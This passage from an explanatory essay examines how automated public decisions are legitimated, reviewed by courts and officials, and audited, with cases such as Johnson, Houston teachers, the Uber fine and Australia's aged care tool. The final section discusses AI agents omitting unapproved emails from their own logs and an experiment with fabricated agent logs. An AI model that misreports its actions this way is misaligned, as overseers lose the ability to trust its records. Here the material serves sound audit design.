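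Stone and Mittelstadt then consider what could make automated power legitimate. Consent must be informed and voluntary, but a person who needs a benefit that only one agency provides has no reasonable alternative. Poorer people tend to have the fewest alternatives, so their consent would be the least meaningful. Another possibility, from John Rawls, is to require justifications that no reasonable citizen could reject. Stone and Mittelstadt think this may work for basic rights, but not for the detailed choices in a decision system. Reasonable people disagree about how many honest claimants an agency may wrongly cut off to catch one more fraudster, and they share no principle for choosing between one and three.

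Stone and Mittelstadt are more hopeful about democratic authorisation, because it does not require agreement. The objection to some people deciding for others is that they have more power, and a procedure in which everyone has equal influence removes that inequality even if many people dislike the result. But democratic authorisation leaves out people without a vote, like the foreign students in "Catch and Revoke", and it works only if the procedure covered the choices that matter. Stone and Mittelstadt assume that an agency with legitimate powers does not need fresh legitimation for everything it does, but they think a new need arises when automation gives power to someone new. For example, American judges have used the COMPAS risk scores in deciding whom to detain before trial. Northpointe, the company that designed the scores, thereby gained a say in who went to jail, which nobody had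 given it.

The claimant's agency could be in the same position. Parliament may have voted, after debate, to let computers stop payments. If a supplier then set the threshold at 0.6 because that was the software's default, the vote did not cover the choice that stopped the claimant's payment.

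## What review by courts and human reviewers checks

The claimant's member of parliament asked who has checked the decision since. If the agency answers that there has been a review, it might mean that a judge examined whether stopping the payment was lawful, that a tribunal heard evidence about the £900, that a second official reread the file, or that someone clicked "confirm" before the payment stopped. Each of these checks could miss a mistake that another would find.

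### Four things called review

Suppose the £900 came from selling her furniture, and the agency ended her benefit because it took the money for wages.

In a *human check*, an official looks at the system's output before it takes effect or soon afterwards. If the file shows only the amount and date of the deposit, he can't learn about the furniture without contacting her. A check afterwards counts as review, in the sense defined earlier, if someone other than the original decider carries it out and can change the result. A check beforehand doesn't count, because it is part of making the decision.

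In an *internal reconsideration*, another official at the same agency looks at the decision again. British claimants usually have to ask for this before they can appeal. The claimant can send a receipt for the furniture, and the official can restore her payment. But he works from the same guidance as the first official, so if it treats every large deposit as income, he may well repeat the mistake.

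In *merits review*, a tribunal independent of the agency decides afresh what the right decision is. It can hear the claimant, read the receipt and replace the agency's decision with its own. Like the agency, it must apply the statute and any valid regulations. Its ruling on the claimant's £900 does not change the 0.6 threshold for anyone else.

*Judicial review* checks whether the agency acted lawfully. A court will not normally decide whether the £900 was wages, but it can consider whether the agency ignored the receipt or lacked the power to end the benefit. It can also strike down a rule, as the High Court in Pretoria did with the bank check on South African grants, which can help people who never went to court.

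| | Question | What it could find in her case | What it can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human check | Should this output take effect? | That the file doesn't support the flag | Stop or continue the payment, if the system allows it |
| Internal reconsideration | Does the agency stand by the decision? | That the £900 came from furniture, if she sends proof | A new decision by the agency |
| Merits review | What is the right decision? | The same, after hearing her | The tribunal's own decision in place of the agency's |
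| Judicial review | Was the decision lawful? | That the agency ignored her proof or lacked the power | Usually that the agency decide again |

She may not have all four available. In Britain, a claimant can generally appeal to a tribunal when the agency ends her benefit, but not when it suspends the benefit. During a suspension, she has to persuade the agency or go to court, which is slow and expensive.

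Some automated steps escape judicial review almost entirely. Daly points out in *Accountable Automated Decision-making* that a regulator that opens a file on someone owes that person no enforceable duty of fairness until it takes concrete steps towards a sanction. The same rule could apply to a model that only selects claims for investigation. Daly expects a court to step in only if there is evidence of a pattern, such as the targeting of one group, and the people affected rarely have access to that evidence. People also don't challenge decisions in their own favour, so a system that wrongly approves some groups more readily than others may never come before a judge.

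### The grounds of judicial review

To win, the person challenging a decision has to show a particular kind of legal fault, known as a ground of review.

An authority must take account of the considerations its statute makes relevant and disregard irrelevant ones. It can break this rule because its software has no field for a relevant fact. When the official could not enter the nurse's message that the claimant was in hospital, the agency left out a relevant fact. If a postcode raised her score, the agency may also have relied on an irrelevant one. Courts usually let the authority decide how much weight a relevant fact deserves. This approach works less well for machine learning models, which may take in ten years of accurate declarations but give them too little weight to ever change a result. It is then unclear whether the agency has considered them at all.

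An authority also acts unlawfully if it *fetters* its discretion by following a policy so rigidly that it no longer exercises any choice. In *British Oxygen* (1970), the Board of Trade refused to pay investment grants for items costing less than £25 each. The company had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 apiece. The House of Lords accepted that the Board could have such a policy, provided that it was willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. The company lost because the Board had listened. An agency that "may" suspend a payment under a statute fetters its discretion if its software suspends every claim scoring above 0.6 and nobody can make an exception. This ground of review does not apply where legislation fixes the outcome, because then there is no discretion to fetter.

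*Irrationality* is the ground of review that comes closest to testing the quality of a decision. Since the *Wednesbury* case of 1947, English courts have asked whether a decision was so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could have made it. Few claimants succeed, but four single mothers did in *Johnson* (2020), a case about Universal Credit. The system calculated each month's benefit from the wages received that month. When a payday at the end of a month fell on a weekend, the women's employers paid them early, and the system counted two months' wages in one month and none in the next. Their income fluctuated, and they lost money overall. The government objected that making an exception in an automated system would be costly and difficult. The Court of Appeal accepted that the threshold for irrationality was very high, but held that no reasonable minister would have left this problem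 unsolved.

The right to a *fair hearing* includes knowing the case against you well enough to answer it. A letter telling the claimant that "our system has identified a risk" gives her nothing to answer. Daly describes a Canadian case, *Barre* (2022), in which a minister produced photographs that seemed to match two refugees with Kenyan students. The refugees objected that the match probably came from facial recognition software, which is notoriously unreliable for Black women and other women of colour, but the tribunal took away their refugee status. The Federal Court set the decision aside, mainly because the tribunal had not given adequate reasons for refusing to ask whether the minister had used such software.

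### The duty to inquire

English law has a separate doctrine, from *Tameside* (1976), about questions that an authority should have asked. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) applies it to officials who act on a computer's recommendation. In *Tameside*, a newly elected council had decided to drop an approved plan to replace its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability. The education secretary doubted that the council could select pupils in time, since teachers were threatening not to cooperate. He called the council's decision unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the plan. Lord Diplock's test was whether the education secretary had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The education secretary knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could manage without them,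 so he had not informed himself adequately.

The duty to inquire is limited. In a 2014 case about where to rebury Richard III, the court said that it is mainly for the authority to decide what to investigate and how far. Even if further inquiries would have been sensible, a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the information it had, which is the *Wednesbury* test again.

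Huq argues that when an AI system materially influences a decision, the official should inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. How much the authority must find out depends on the statute and on how heavily it relies on the system. Paul Craig, the author of a leading textbook on administrative law, also thinks AI should make the duty to inquire more demanding, but doubts that the *Wednesbury* standard is strict enough. Huq replies that the standard can stay as it is, because when an authority relies substantially on a recommendation, information about the system's reliability becomes central to the decision, and deciding without it may be irrational.

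The fraud flag is a good test of this reply. An official who stops a claimant's payment because of the flag alone needs to know that only 27% of flagged claimants are fraudsters, while one who first confirms the claimant's job with her employer hardly needs to know how often the flag is right. On Huq's approach, an agency that had never tried to find this out would struggle to defend its decision. But if it had asked, and the supplier had truthfully answered that the system was 95% accurate, a judge who had not thought about base rates might well conclude that a reasonable authority could be satisfied with that. Huq is probably right that the existing test is adequate, but only if the court recognises that the relevant figure is the 27%.

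The missing figure may also not exist. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* considers *Tameside* as one of the routes for challenging public bodies that fail to collect information about how their own systems perform. An agency that never counts its wrong flags would be an obvious candidate for such a challenge.

### Decisions that survive review

A court that upholds a decision has found no legal fault in it, but the decision may still be wrong. Suppose the agency improves its flag until it is right 60% of the time. A judge would probably not call it irrational to stop payments on that basis. Yet if a wrongful stop does three times as much harm as a rightful one does good, stopping a hundred flagged payments would do 60 units of good and 120 of harm. The judge could agree with that calculation and still uphold the stops if she accepts that a reasonable agency could have judged the harm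 to be smaller.

The judge may also lack the evidence. Daly explains that a court generally works from the information that was before the decision-maker at the time. If the claimant finds her receipt a month after the decision, the judge may have to ignore it. Facts about how people work with a system are even less likely to reach the court. In Canada, software approves simple visa applications as eligible and leaves the harder ones to officers. Daly suspects that officers who see only hard cases may become more suspicious of all of them, but nothing in an applicant's file would reveal this.

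In *Houston Federation of Teachers* (2017), the court made one deferential ruling and one demanding one. The school district in Houston, Texas, scored its teachers by how much their pupils' test results had improved, and it could end a teacher's employment over low scores. A software company, SAS, calculated the scores and kept its method secret, even from the district. The teachers' expert had limited access to the method during the case but could not reproduce the scores.

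The teachers argued that the method was too unreliable to be a rational basis for dismissal. The judge rejected this argument because the constitutional standard of rationality allows a government to use imprecise methods. But he allowed their claim about fair procedure to proceed. A teacher facing dismissal is entitled to enough detail to show any error in the grounds for it, and these teachers could not find out whether someone had mistyped their data or the code contained an error. The district did not verify the scores either. Correcting a mistake in one teacher's score would have required recalculating the scores for the entire district, which could have changed her colleagues' scores. The two sides settled before trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores the teachers could not verify.

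The judge never found that any particular score was wrong. The trouble was that nobody outside SAS could have found out. When an agency defends a decision by mentioning review, it may be making any of four claims:

- the decision is *reviewable*, because there is a route and the necessary records exist;
- it *was reviewed*, because someone used the route;
- it *survived review*, because the reviewer left it in place;
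- the review was *capable of finding the error*, because the reviewer had the information, the skill and the power to ask the question that would have revealed it.

In Houston the records existed, but a hearing could not have exposed a miscalculated score. So a dismissal upheld at a hearing would have been no more likely to rest on a correct score than it was before the hearing.

The same is true, to a lesser degree, of any weak review. Suppose that half of an agency's contested decisions are wrong, and that its reviewers uphold 95% of the right ones and 90% of the wrong ones. The probability that an upheld decision is right is then 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%, up from 50% before the review. If the reviewers upheld only 20% of the wrong ones, it would be about 83%. Agencies often publish the percentage of decisions that survive review, but that percentage means little without knowing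 how often the reviewers miss mistakes.

Whether a review finds a mistake also depends on the kind of mistake. A tribunal is well placed to discover that the £900 came from furniture, but would struggle to discover that the threshold is too low. The reverse may be true of a court, but only if the threshold is low enough to be unlawful.

### The right to human intervention

European data protection law provides a more modest form of review than a court or tribunal does. Where a contract or explicit consent permits a solely automated decision, Article 22(3) of the GDPR requires the organisation to let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. The reviewer can be an employee of the organisation that made the decision, and the Article does not specify what he must examine or when he must change the decision.

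The National Law Review advises companies that routinely approving a system's recommendations is unlikely to be enough, and that reviewers need sufficient information and the authority to depart from them. The Dutch data protection authority said in draft guidance from March 2025 that reviewers must have real power to overrule the system and must use it when they should.

Britain replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated if there is no *meaningful* human involvement. To judge this, organisations must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Article 22B restricts decisions that use sensitive data. Article 22C requires organisations to give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.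 Article 22D allows ministers to make further rules, for instance about which kinds of human involvement are meaningful. According to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), a British company can now rely on its legitimate interests to automate a decision, which EU law does not allow, but only if it provides such safeguards.

Huq notes that the Article 22C safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if an AI system strongly influenced them. If an official properly considers the flag on the claimant before stopping her payment, she has no right under Article 22C to have a person review the decision, though she keeps any right of appeal under benefit law. Excluding these decisions makes sense if officials who properly consider flags notice the mistaken ones.

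In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty so far under Article 22, over decisions that no human had considered. According to the summary in the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's system temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or when customers' ratings were too low, and permanently deactivated them if the ratings stayed low. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were inactive. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered incidents between 2018 and 2022. The authority found that Uber had broken the prohibition on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them. The French regulator, CNIL, which worked with the Dutch authority, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in *Automated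 decisions* (2026).

Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final judgment. According to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026), the company calls the fine disproportionate and says it ended the fraud process in 2021 and ratings-based deactivations in 2022. It also says its current policies provide for human review and let drivers dispute a suspension.

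Under the finding, a driver who had cheated customers was as entitled to a human decision as one who had not. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* reports that Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said a human should have looked at the decisions first. This standard is stricter than Article 22(3), under which the human intervention can come after the account has been blocked. It may not last, because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to turn Article 22 into a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions, even where a person could have made them.

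### Whether human reviewers notice mistakes

All these rules assume that a person who looks at a wrong output has a good chance of recognising it. Psychologists have doubted this since studying aircraft crews in the 1990s. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023) quotes Mosier and Skitka's definition of automation bias, roughly the tendency to rely on a computer's cues instead of looking carefully for information. According to the article, this bias is most relevant where an official works alongside an automated process.

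Much of the recent evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can plant errors and know the right answer. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases each, with recommendations from a language model. All 44 had been trained to use AI. For half of them, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate mistakes. These doctors scored 73.3% on average for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others.

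Explaining a model's output may not help reviewers catch its errors. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing problems. Unaided, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A deliberately biased model, which might for instance diagnose pneumonia in anyone over a certain age, lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Some clinicians also saw images highlighting the parts of the X-ray that the model had used. These parts were often irrelevant to the disease, which was a clue that something was wrong, but most clinicians apparently did not use it. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

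*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. This counts against the idea that officials especially trust computers, but they could still defer too much to both algorithms and experts.

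The most encouraging evidence comes from a study of real decisions, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), which examined the use of Allegheny County's child maltreatment tool after a technical fault had caused it to display some wrong scores. Call workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records, so they had independent grounds for doubting the score.

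People can rely on a computer's errors even when they have correct information from another source. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an experiment in which students monitored instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and everyone had other instruments that were always right. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to report, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time.

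None of these figures can be applied directly to a welfare office, where mistakes have different causes and officials see many more cases. But they help to show how good a human check would have to be. The agency's system flags 180 fraudsters and 490 honest claimants. If officials caught 35% of the wrong flags, as the students did, and never let a fraudster go, about 319 honest people would still lose their payments, and the share of fraudsters among the stopped claims would rise only from 27% to 36%. To reach the 75% that would justify stopping payments under the ratio of three to one, officials would have to catch 430 of the 490 wrong flags, or 88%. They might do that by telephoning each claimant, but they are very unlikely to do it by looking at the score.

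### Assessors who could not change the answer

Assessors in Australia's aged care system have the opposite problem, because they can notice a mistake but can't correct it. They record older people's needs, and the Integrated Assessment Tool works out the result. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* explains that one algorithm helps determine the level of funding and another the person's place in the queue. Assessors still help prepare the support plan and approve some services, but they can't change the tool's answer on eligibility, funding or priority, even when they consider it clinically inappropriate. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, officials told a Senate inquiry that the government had decided before its 2024–25 budget to remove the power to override the tool. The change took effect on 1 November 2025.

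An internal email in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) describes how "assessment delegates" decide each person's classification under section 78 of the Aged Care Act. They must use the methods laid down in the rules, so an authorised person makes each decision but has no choice about the outcome.

This limits what the other kinds of review can achieve. An official who reconsiders a classification, or a tribunal that decides it afresh, can correct a wrong entry about whether someone can climb stairs. If every entry is right and the result is still absurd, they have to follow the same rules and should get the same result. By the middle of 2026, 834 people had asked for internal review, but for some of them it may not have been able to correct what was wrong. It would also be difficult to argue that officials had fettered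 their discretion, because the rules leave them none. A court could consider whether the rules themselves are valid.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about the federal government, published a report on 26 October 2026 that found the department's administration of the system unreasonable. One family had complained that their mother, who has a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months. *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* (Orange City Life) quotes a passage in which Anderson wrote that the department had misunderstood important parts of its own legal framework and might still misunderstand them. He made ten recommendations, including a change in the law to let assessors override the tool. By late November, a Senate committee had also called for this in an interim report (Yesil, 2026, *Australia Senate Demands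 Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*).

The government has preferred other remedies. Egan's *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (2026) reports that it opposed the override bill that the Senate passed in the middle of the year, and that the minister, Sam Rae, promised a separate form of human oversight. The department has since let assessors reopen and amend an assessment, which critics quoted in The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* call a workaround. Editing helps when the assessor recorded something wrongly, but if everything was recorded correctly, she can get a better result only by entering something less accurate, and a system that rewards this will soon have unreliable data. A further route, for exceptional circumstances, should open in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth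 Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

Anderson did not test whether the algorithm's answers were clinically right, and he recommended that someone independent do so. Without such a test, nobody can say how often assessors who disagree with the tool are correct. Complaints and objections don't show this, because complaints come mostly from people who received too little, and the assessors who object have seen one person at a time. An override can be justified even if assessors are sometimes wrong, because an assessor who has visited someone at home knows things the tool does not record. But how freely assessors should use it, and whether a second person should have to agree, depends on error rates that individual reviews are not designed to measure.

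## What audits and records can show

To find out how often the aged care tool is wrong, someone would have to compare many of its answers with independent assessments of the same people. That would be an *algorithmic audit*, a systematic check of a decision system against criteria the auditor has chosen beforehand. A tribunal hears the case the claimant brings and can restore her payment. An auditor chooses which cases to examine, usually many, and reports on the system. Auditors generally can't restore payments, though a regulator that audits a firm may have the power to order changes.

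Auditors need to set their criteria before seeing the results because most systems do well on some measure. An agency that chose its measure afterwards could report that its fraud flag was 95% accurate and leave out that 73% of the people it flagged were honest. This is a particular risk when an organisation audits itself. Cobbe and colleagues also mention audits by regulators and other outside investigators, and audits by organisations of their suppliers.

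### Eight errors in a sample of 400

Suppose an agency has made 100,000 decisions, and an auditor examines a random sample of 400 and finds 8 errors. The estimated error rate is 8/400, or 2%. Another sample would probably have contained a few more errors or a few less. The standard error, which measures this variation, is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 400), or about 0.7 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so it runs from about 0.6% to 3.4%. (The formula is rough when there are so few errors. An exact method gives about 0.9% to 3.9%.)

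The agency has therefore probably made between 600 and 3,400 wrong decisions, with a best estimate of 2,000. The auditor has identified eight of them. If the estimate is right, another 1,992 unidentified people have received a wrong decision.

Finding out what the errors have in common would help these people more than a larger sample would. If six of the eight involved an unused flight booking, the agency could search all 100,000 records for such bookings and reopen those cases. Examining 1,600 cases would halve the width of the interval, but would identify only about 32 wrong decisions.

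The 2% includes only errors that the auditor could recognise. If she reads a file that shows the claimant's £900 deposit but doesn't mention the furniture, she will count the decision as correct. If her method misses half of all errors, the best estimate rises to 4%. The interval does not account for missed errors.

An average can also hide a high error rate in a small group. Suppose the sample includes 20 people who needed an interpreter, and the auditor finds no errors among them. Even if the agency got 14% of such cases wrong, a sample of 20 would still have about a 5% chance of containing no errors. An auditor worried about this group should take a separate, larger sample of it.

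### What audits test

An audit of *performance* tests how often a system's outputs are correct, so the auditor has to know the correct output for each case, which is often difficult to establish. An agency that investigates only the claimants it flags will seldom learn about the fraudsters it didn't flag, and a bank never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

An audit of *disparities* compares results between groups, such as men and women. The auditor has to know who belongs to which group and choose what to compare. Cobbe and colleagues describe a dispute about an American system for predicting whether defendants would reoffend. Looking only at people who stayed out of trouble, critics found that the system had rated Black defendants medium or high risk at over twice the rate for white defendants. The developers answered that the system was fair because, among defendants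 with the same score, roughly the same percentage of each group reoffended.

Both sides could be right about the figures. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 defendants, of whom 500 reoffend in group A and 200 in group B. The system flags 500 people in group A, of whom 300 reoffend, and 200 people in group B, of whom 120 reoffend. In both groups, 60% of the people it flags reoffend, and it flags 60% of those who reoffend. Yet it wrongly flags 40% of the people in group A who don't reoffend (200 of 500), compared with 10% in group B (80 of 800). As long as the groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect system can't make all three percentages equal. An auditor can report all three, but she can't calculate which matters most for fairness.

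An audit of *legal compliance* checks decisions against the law, for instance whether an official with the necessary authority took each one and whether the letters gave the real grounds. An audit of the *development process* examines how people built the system, such as whether they tested it on recent cases before using it. Good procedures make a good system more likely, but a team can follow them all and still build a model that performs badly.

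What an auditor can find out in any of these audits depends on her access:

| Access | What the auditor can do | What she still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Records of past decisions and outcomes | Estimate error rates and compare groups | Which input caused a difference |
| Permission to submit test cases | Change one input and see whether the output changes | What the developers trained the model to predict, and on which data |
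| The code, model and training data | Repeat the calculation and look for errors in the data | Why someone chose the threshold, and what officials do with the score |
| Internal documents and staff | Find out who made these choices and why | Whether the system works as the documents describe |

Arcuschin and colleagues found hidden influences in language models using black-box access, in which an auditor sees only inputs and outputs. In Houston, the teachers' expert had too little access to reproduce the scores. A 2024 paper by Casper and colleagues, cited in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026), concludes that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit.

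### New York City's hiring audits

A law can require an audit without requiring anyone to justify the system. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that substantially helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The city's consumer and worker protection department has enforced the law since July 2023.

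The auditor has to calculate how often the tool selects people, or how highly it scores them, for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. She then divides each group's figure by the highest group's figure to get its impact ratio. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75.

The law does not say what ratio is acceptable. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an employer doesn't have to take any particular action because of the results. It could publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool without breaking this law. The department invites complaints about a missing audit, summary or notice, and refers claims of discrimination to the city's human rights commission.

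The ratios also don't show whether the tool selects people who can do the job. A program that chose candidates by tossing a coin would have ratios close to 1 if enough people applied, but there would be no good reason for its choices. One response in the City of New York's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* warned that the audits would be misleading because they ignored the validity of the scores. Conversely, an employer might have a good reason for a ratio of 0.75, such as a qualification that the job requires and fewer women hold.

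An employer may have to justify its use of an automated tool under discrimination law. The National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* describes a change to New York State's human rights law, signed in December 2025, which expressly recognises claims based on a practice's discriminatory effect. An employer whose tool has such an effect must show that using it is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and that no less discriminatory practice would meet the need. An impact ratio published from an audit could help a rejected candidate start such a claim, but the audit does not cover the employer's defence.

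It is also unclear how many employers comply with the audit duty. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published an audit of the department's work. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and found that the department handled complaints badly and reviewed employers' compliance inaccurately. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide and a weaker source, reports that among 32 companies, the department had found one breach, whereas the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible ones. The department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

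### Records of the whole process

An auditor who arrives after the event depends on what the organisation has kept. Cobbe and colleagues therefore want organisations to plan their records before they buy or build a system. They divide automated decision-making into four stages, with twelve steps between them:

- *Commissioning* covers defining the problem, assessing the system's likely impact and procurement. The welfare agency would record why it wanted a fraud system, what risks it foresaw and what it agreed with the supplier. The contract should also let the agency audit the supplier and obtain information from it.
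- *Model building* covers collecting the data, preparing it, training the model and testing it. Developers would record where the data came from, which measures stand in for something else, and which alternatives they rejected. A school's model might use grades to represent success, for example, and a reviewer would need to know that someone had made this choice.
- *Decision-making* covers deployment, use and consequences. The records would include the claimant's data, her score, what the official saw on his screen, what he did, and the letter that followed.
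- *Investigation* covers audits and the disclosure of information to outsiders. The agency would record who carried out each audit, what they found and what it changed as a result.

For the third stage, Cobbe and colleagues insist on records of what actually happens, because daily practice often departs from the manual. A reviewer would need the computer log, for example, to discover that officials confirm most flags within five seconds when the manual tells them to read every file.

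Cobbe and colleagues prefer such records to explanations of the model partly because courts already review decisions this way. A judge can find out whether an official relied on an irrelevant fact without knowing how the official's brain works. Similarly, a reviewer can often tell whether an agency considered something irrelevant by looking at which inputs the designers selected, which data they used for training and what the agency entered about the claimant. Cobbe and colleagues also think it is unfair to expect people to understand and challenge models they had no real choice about.

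Another reason is what they call *unwitting opacity*, which arises when people don't record something because they don't realise it will matter. If nobody wrote down why the agency chose a threshold of 0.6, no method for explaining the model can recover the reason.

This argument is strong for reviewers examining the whole system but weaker for the claimant's adviser, who wants to know which facts raised the flag. The records may show that the agency entered both the £900 and the change of address, but not how much each contributed to the score. Cobbe and colleagues allow for this by including explanations of the model among the records that may be useful at the third stage.

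Cobbe and colleagues also warn against recording everything. A reviewer may not find the important document among millions, and detailed files about claimants could leak or attract police interest. The records should therefore be accurate, proportionate, comprehensible and relevant to whoever will use them. Cobbe and colleagues do not say how a particular agency could achieve this, and they leave the format of the records to later work.

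### Whether a record is good enough

Brandes proposes a format for the record of a single decision. The record should be true, and a reader who has only the record and the documents it cites should be able to explain the decision, see what it may be relied on for, work through it again, and challenge it. The record should identify any part of the decision that can't be repeated, such as an official's judgement. Brandes derives ten questions from these four uses. Some are familiar, such as who decided and under which rule. A less familiar one is what the decision does *not* establish. For example, if an agency suspends a payment while it makes enquiries, the record should make clear that nobody has found the claimant guilty of fraud, in case another agency assumes otherwise.

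Brandes distinguishes four properties of a record:

| Property | What it means | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance | The record has the required parts, with entries that are not blank and don't contradict one another | Software can check it |
| Adequacy | The entries are specific enough to use | Someone has to read the record |
| Fidelity | What the record says about the decision is true | Someone has to compare it with evidence from outside the record |
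| Merits | The decision was right | Someone has to examine the decision itself |

A sufficient record, in Brandes's sense, is adequate and faithful, but the decision it documents can still be wrong. In one invented example, a system applies a rule to a change made to a medical trial before patients started to enrol, although the rule covers only changes made after that point. The record accurately gives the rule and the dates, so a reader can find the mistake. In another example, someone has altered the record of a split vote to show it as unanimous. The altered record looks just as good as a true one, so a reader could discover the falsehood only by checking the original votes.

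Brandes also tested how well software can detect defects in records. He or she made 164 variants of three invented records, and each variant had a single defect. A basic check of the records' structure rejected all 51 variants that lacked a required section and none of the other 113, in which an entry was blank, a specialised field was missing or two parts conflicted. Three further checks caught the rest. Brandes designed both the defects and the checks, so these numbers don't show how many defects the checks would catch in real records. A more informative result is that the basic check accepted a record in which all 19 fields that answer the ten questions were blank.

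The real records in the study come from online platforms. The EU's Digital Services Act requires a platform that removes or restricts a user's content to give the user a statement of reasons, and platforms also submit these statements to a public database. Brandes put the platforms in random order and took one statement from each until there were 25. The database has a field for explaining why the content broke the rule, but in 18 of the 25 statements the platform wrote nothing that explained this. The number rose to 24 on a stricter reading, which did not count phrases such as "Photo Quality Issue" as a finding about the particular item. In the remaining statement, the platform said that a browser extension had requested two permissions it did not use.

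One platform filled in the required field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". Another stated that it had entered the date of its decision as the date of the content, because it didn't know the real date and couldn't upload the statement without one. None of the statements described how to challenge the decision, but the database has no field for this. The law requires platforms to include these instructions in the version they send to the user, which Brandes did not examine.

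The study is thin evidence about platforms in general. It is a single-author preprint, and all its records except these 25 statements are synthetic. A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked the grades, but no independent person repeated the work. Brandes adopted the stricter reading only after seeing 13 of the statements. The 25 statements come from a database of more than 4.7 billion, and all but two date from the same day. The study does show that a required field can contain a useless answer, because a single example is enough to establish that.

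### Records written by the audited party

People may also change records when they expect an audit. Brandes cites a survey by Chappidi and colleagues of 100 practitioners. Most of those who had seen record-keeping change their organisation thought the change was positive, but some described colleagues falsifying records. In one account, staff altered records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards.

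An omission is even harder to detect than a false entry, because there is nothing to check. Zhao and colleagues show why in a paper about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as sending email. They imagine a firm that claims a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. To make the claim checkable, the firm and the auditor must agree on which policy and emails it covers, which records would be enough to decide it, and who writes those records. They must also agree on how the auditor will decide whether the records support the claim, contradict it, or are not enough to decide it.

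Suppose the auditor has only the agent's own log, which lists two emails, both approved. If the agent sent only those two, the firm's claim that every email was approved is true. But the agent may also have sent a third without approval and left it out of the log, which would make the claim false. The log would be the same either way, so any rule that relies on it alone must give the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong if there was a third email, and "contradicted" would be wrong if there wasn't. A rule that never gives a wrong verdict must therefore return "undecidable" for this log.

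Digital signatures do not show whether a log was complete or accurate when it was written. A firm can link its log entries so that altering one later breaks the chain, but the chain stays intact if the agent sends an email and never logs it. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment in which Dai and colleagues introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's software kept about itself. Linking the entries exposed none of them, whereas a separate log kept outside that software exposed all 28.

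The auditor therefore needs a record from someone the audited party does not control. In the firm's case, this could be the log of a mail gateway that another team runs and that every outgoing email has to pass through. If the log shows an email from the agent that is missing from a complete, independent list of approvals, that one email disproves the firm's claim. To support the claim, the auditor would have to match every email in the log with an approval and make sure that no email could bypass the gateway.

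Zhao and colleagues prove these results for a simplified model in which the independent records are always accurate. Their example is invented, and they did not test the method on a real organisation. But the argument about omissions doesn't depend on anything specific to AI agents. Suppose the welfare agency claims that an official approves every stop, and its log lists 670 stopped payments, each with an official's approval. If a separate payment office recorded 690, the auditor can ask about the 20 cases missing from the agency's log. For the other 670, the logged approvals still don't show that the official read the file or understood the flag.

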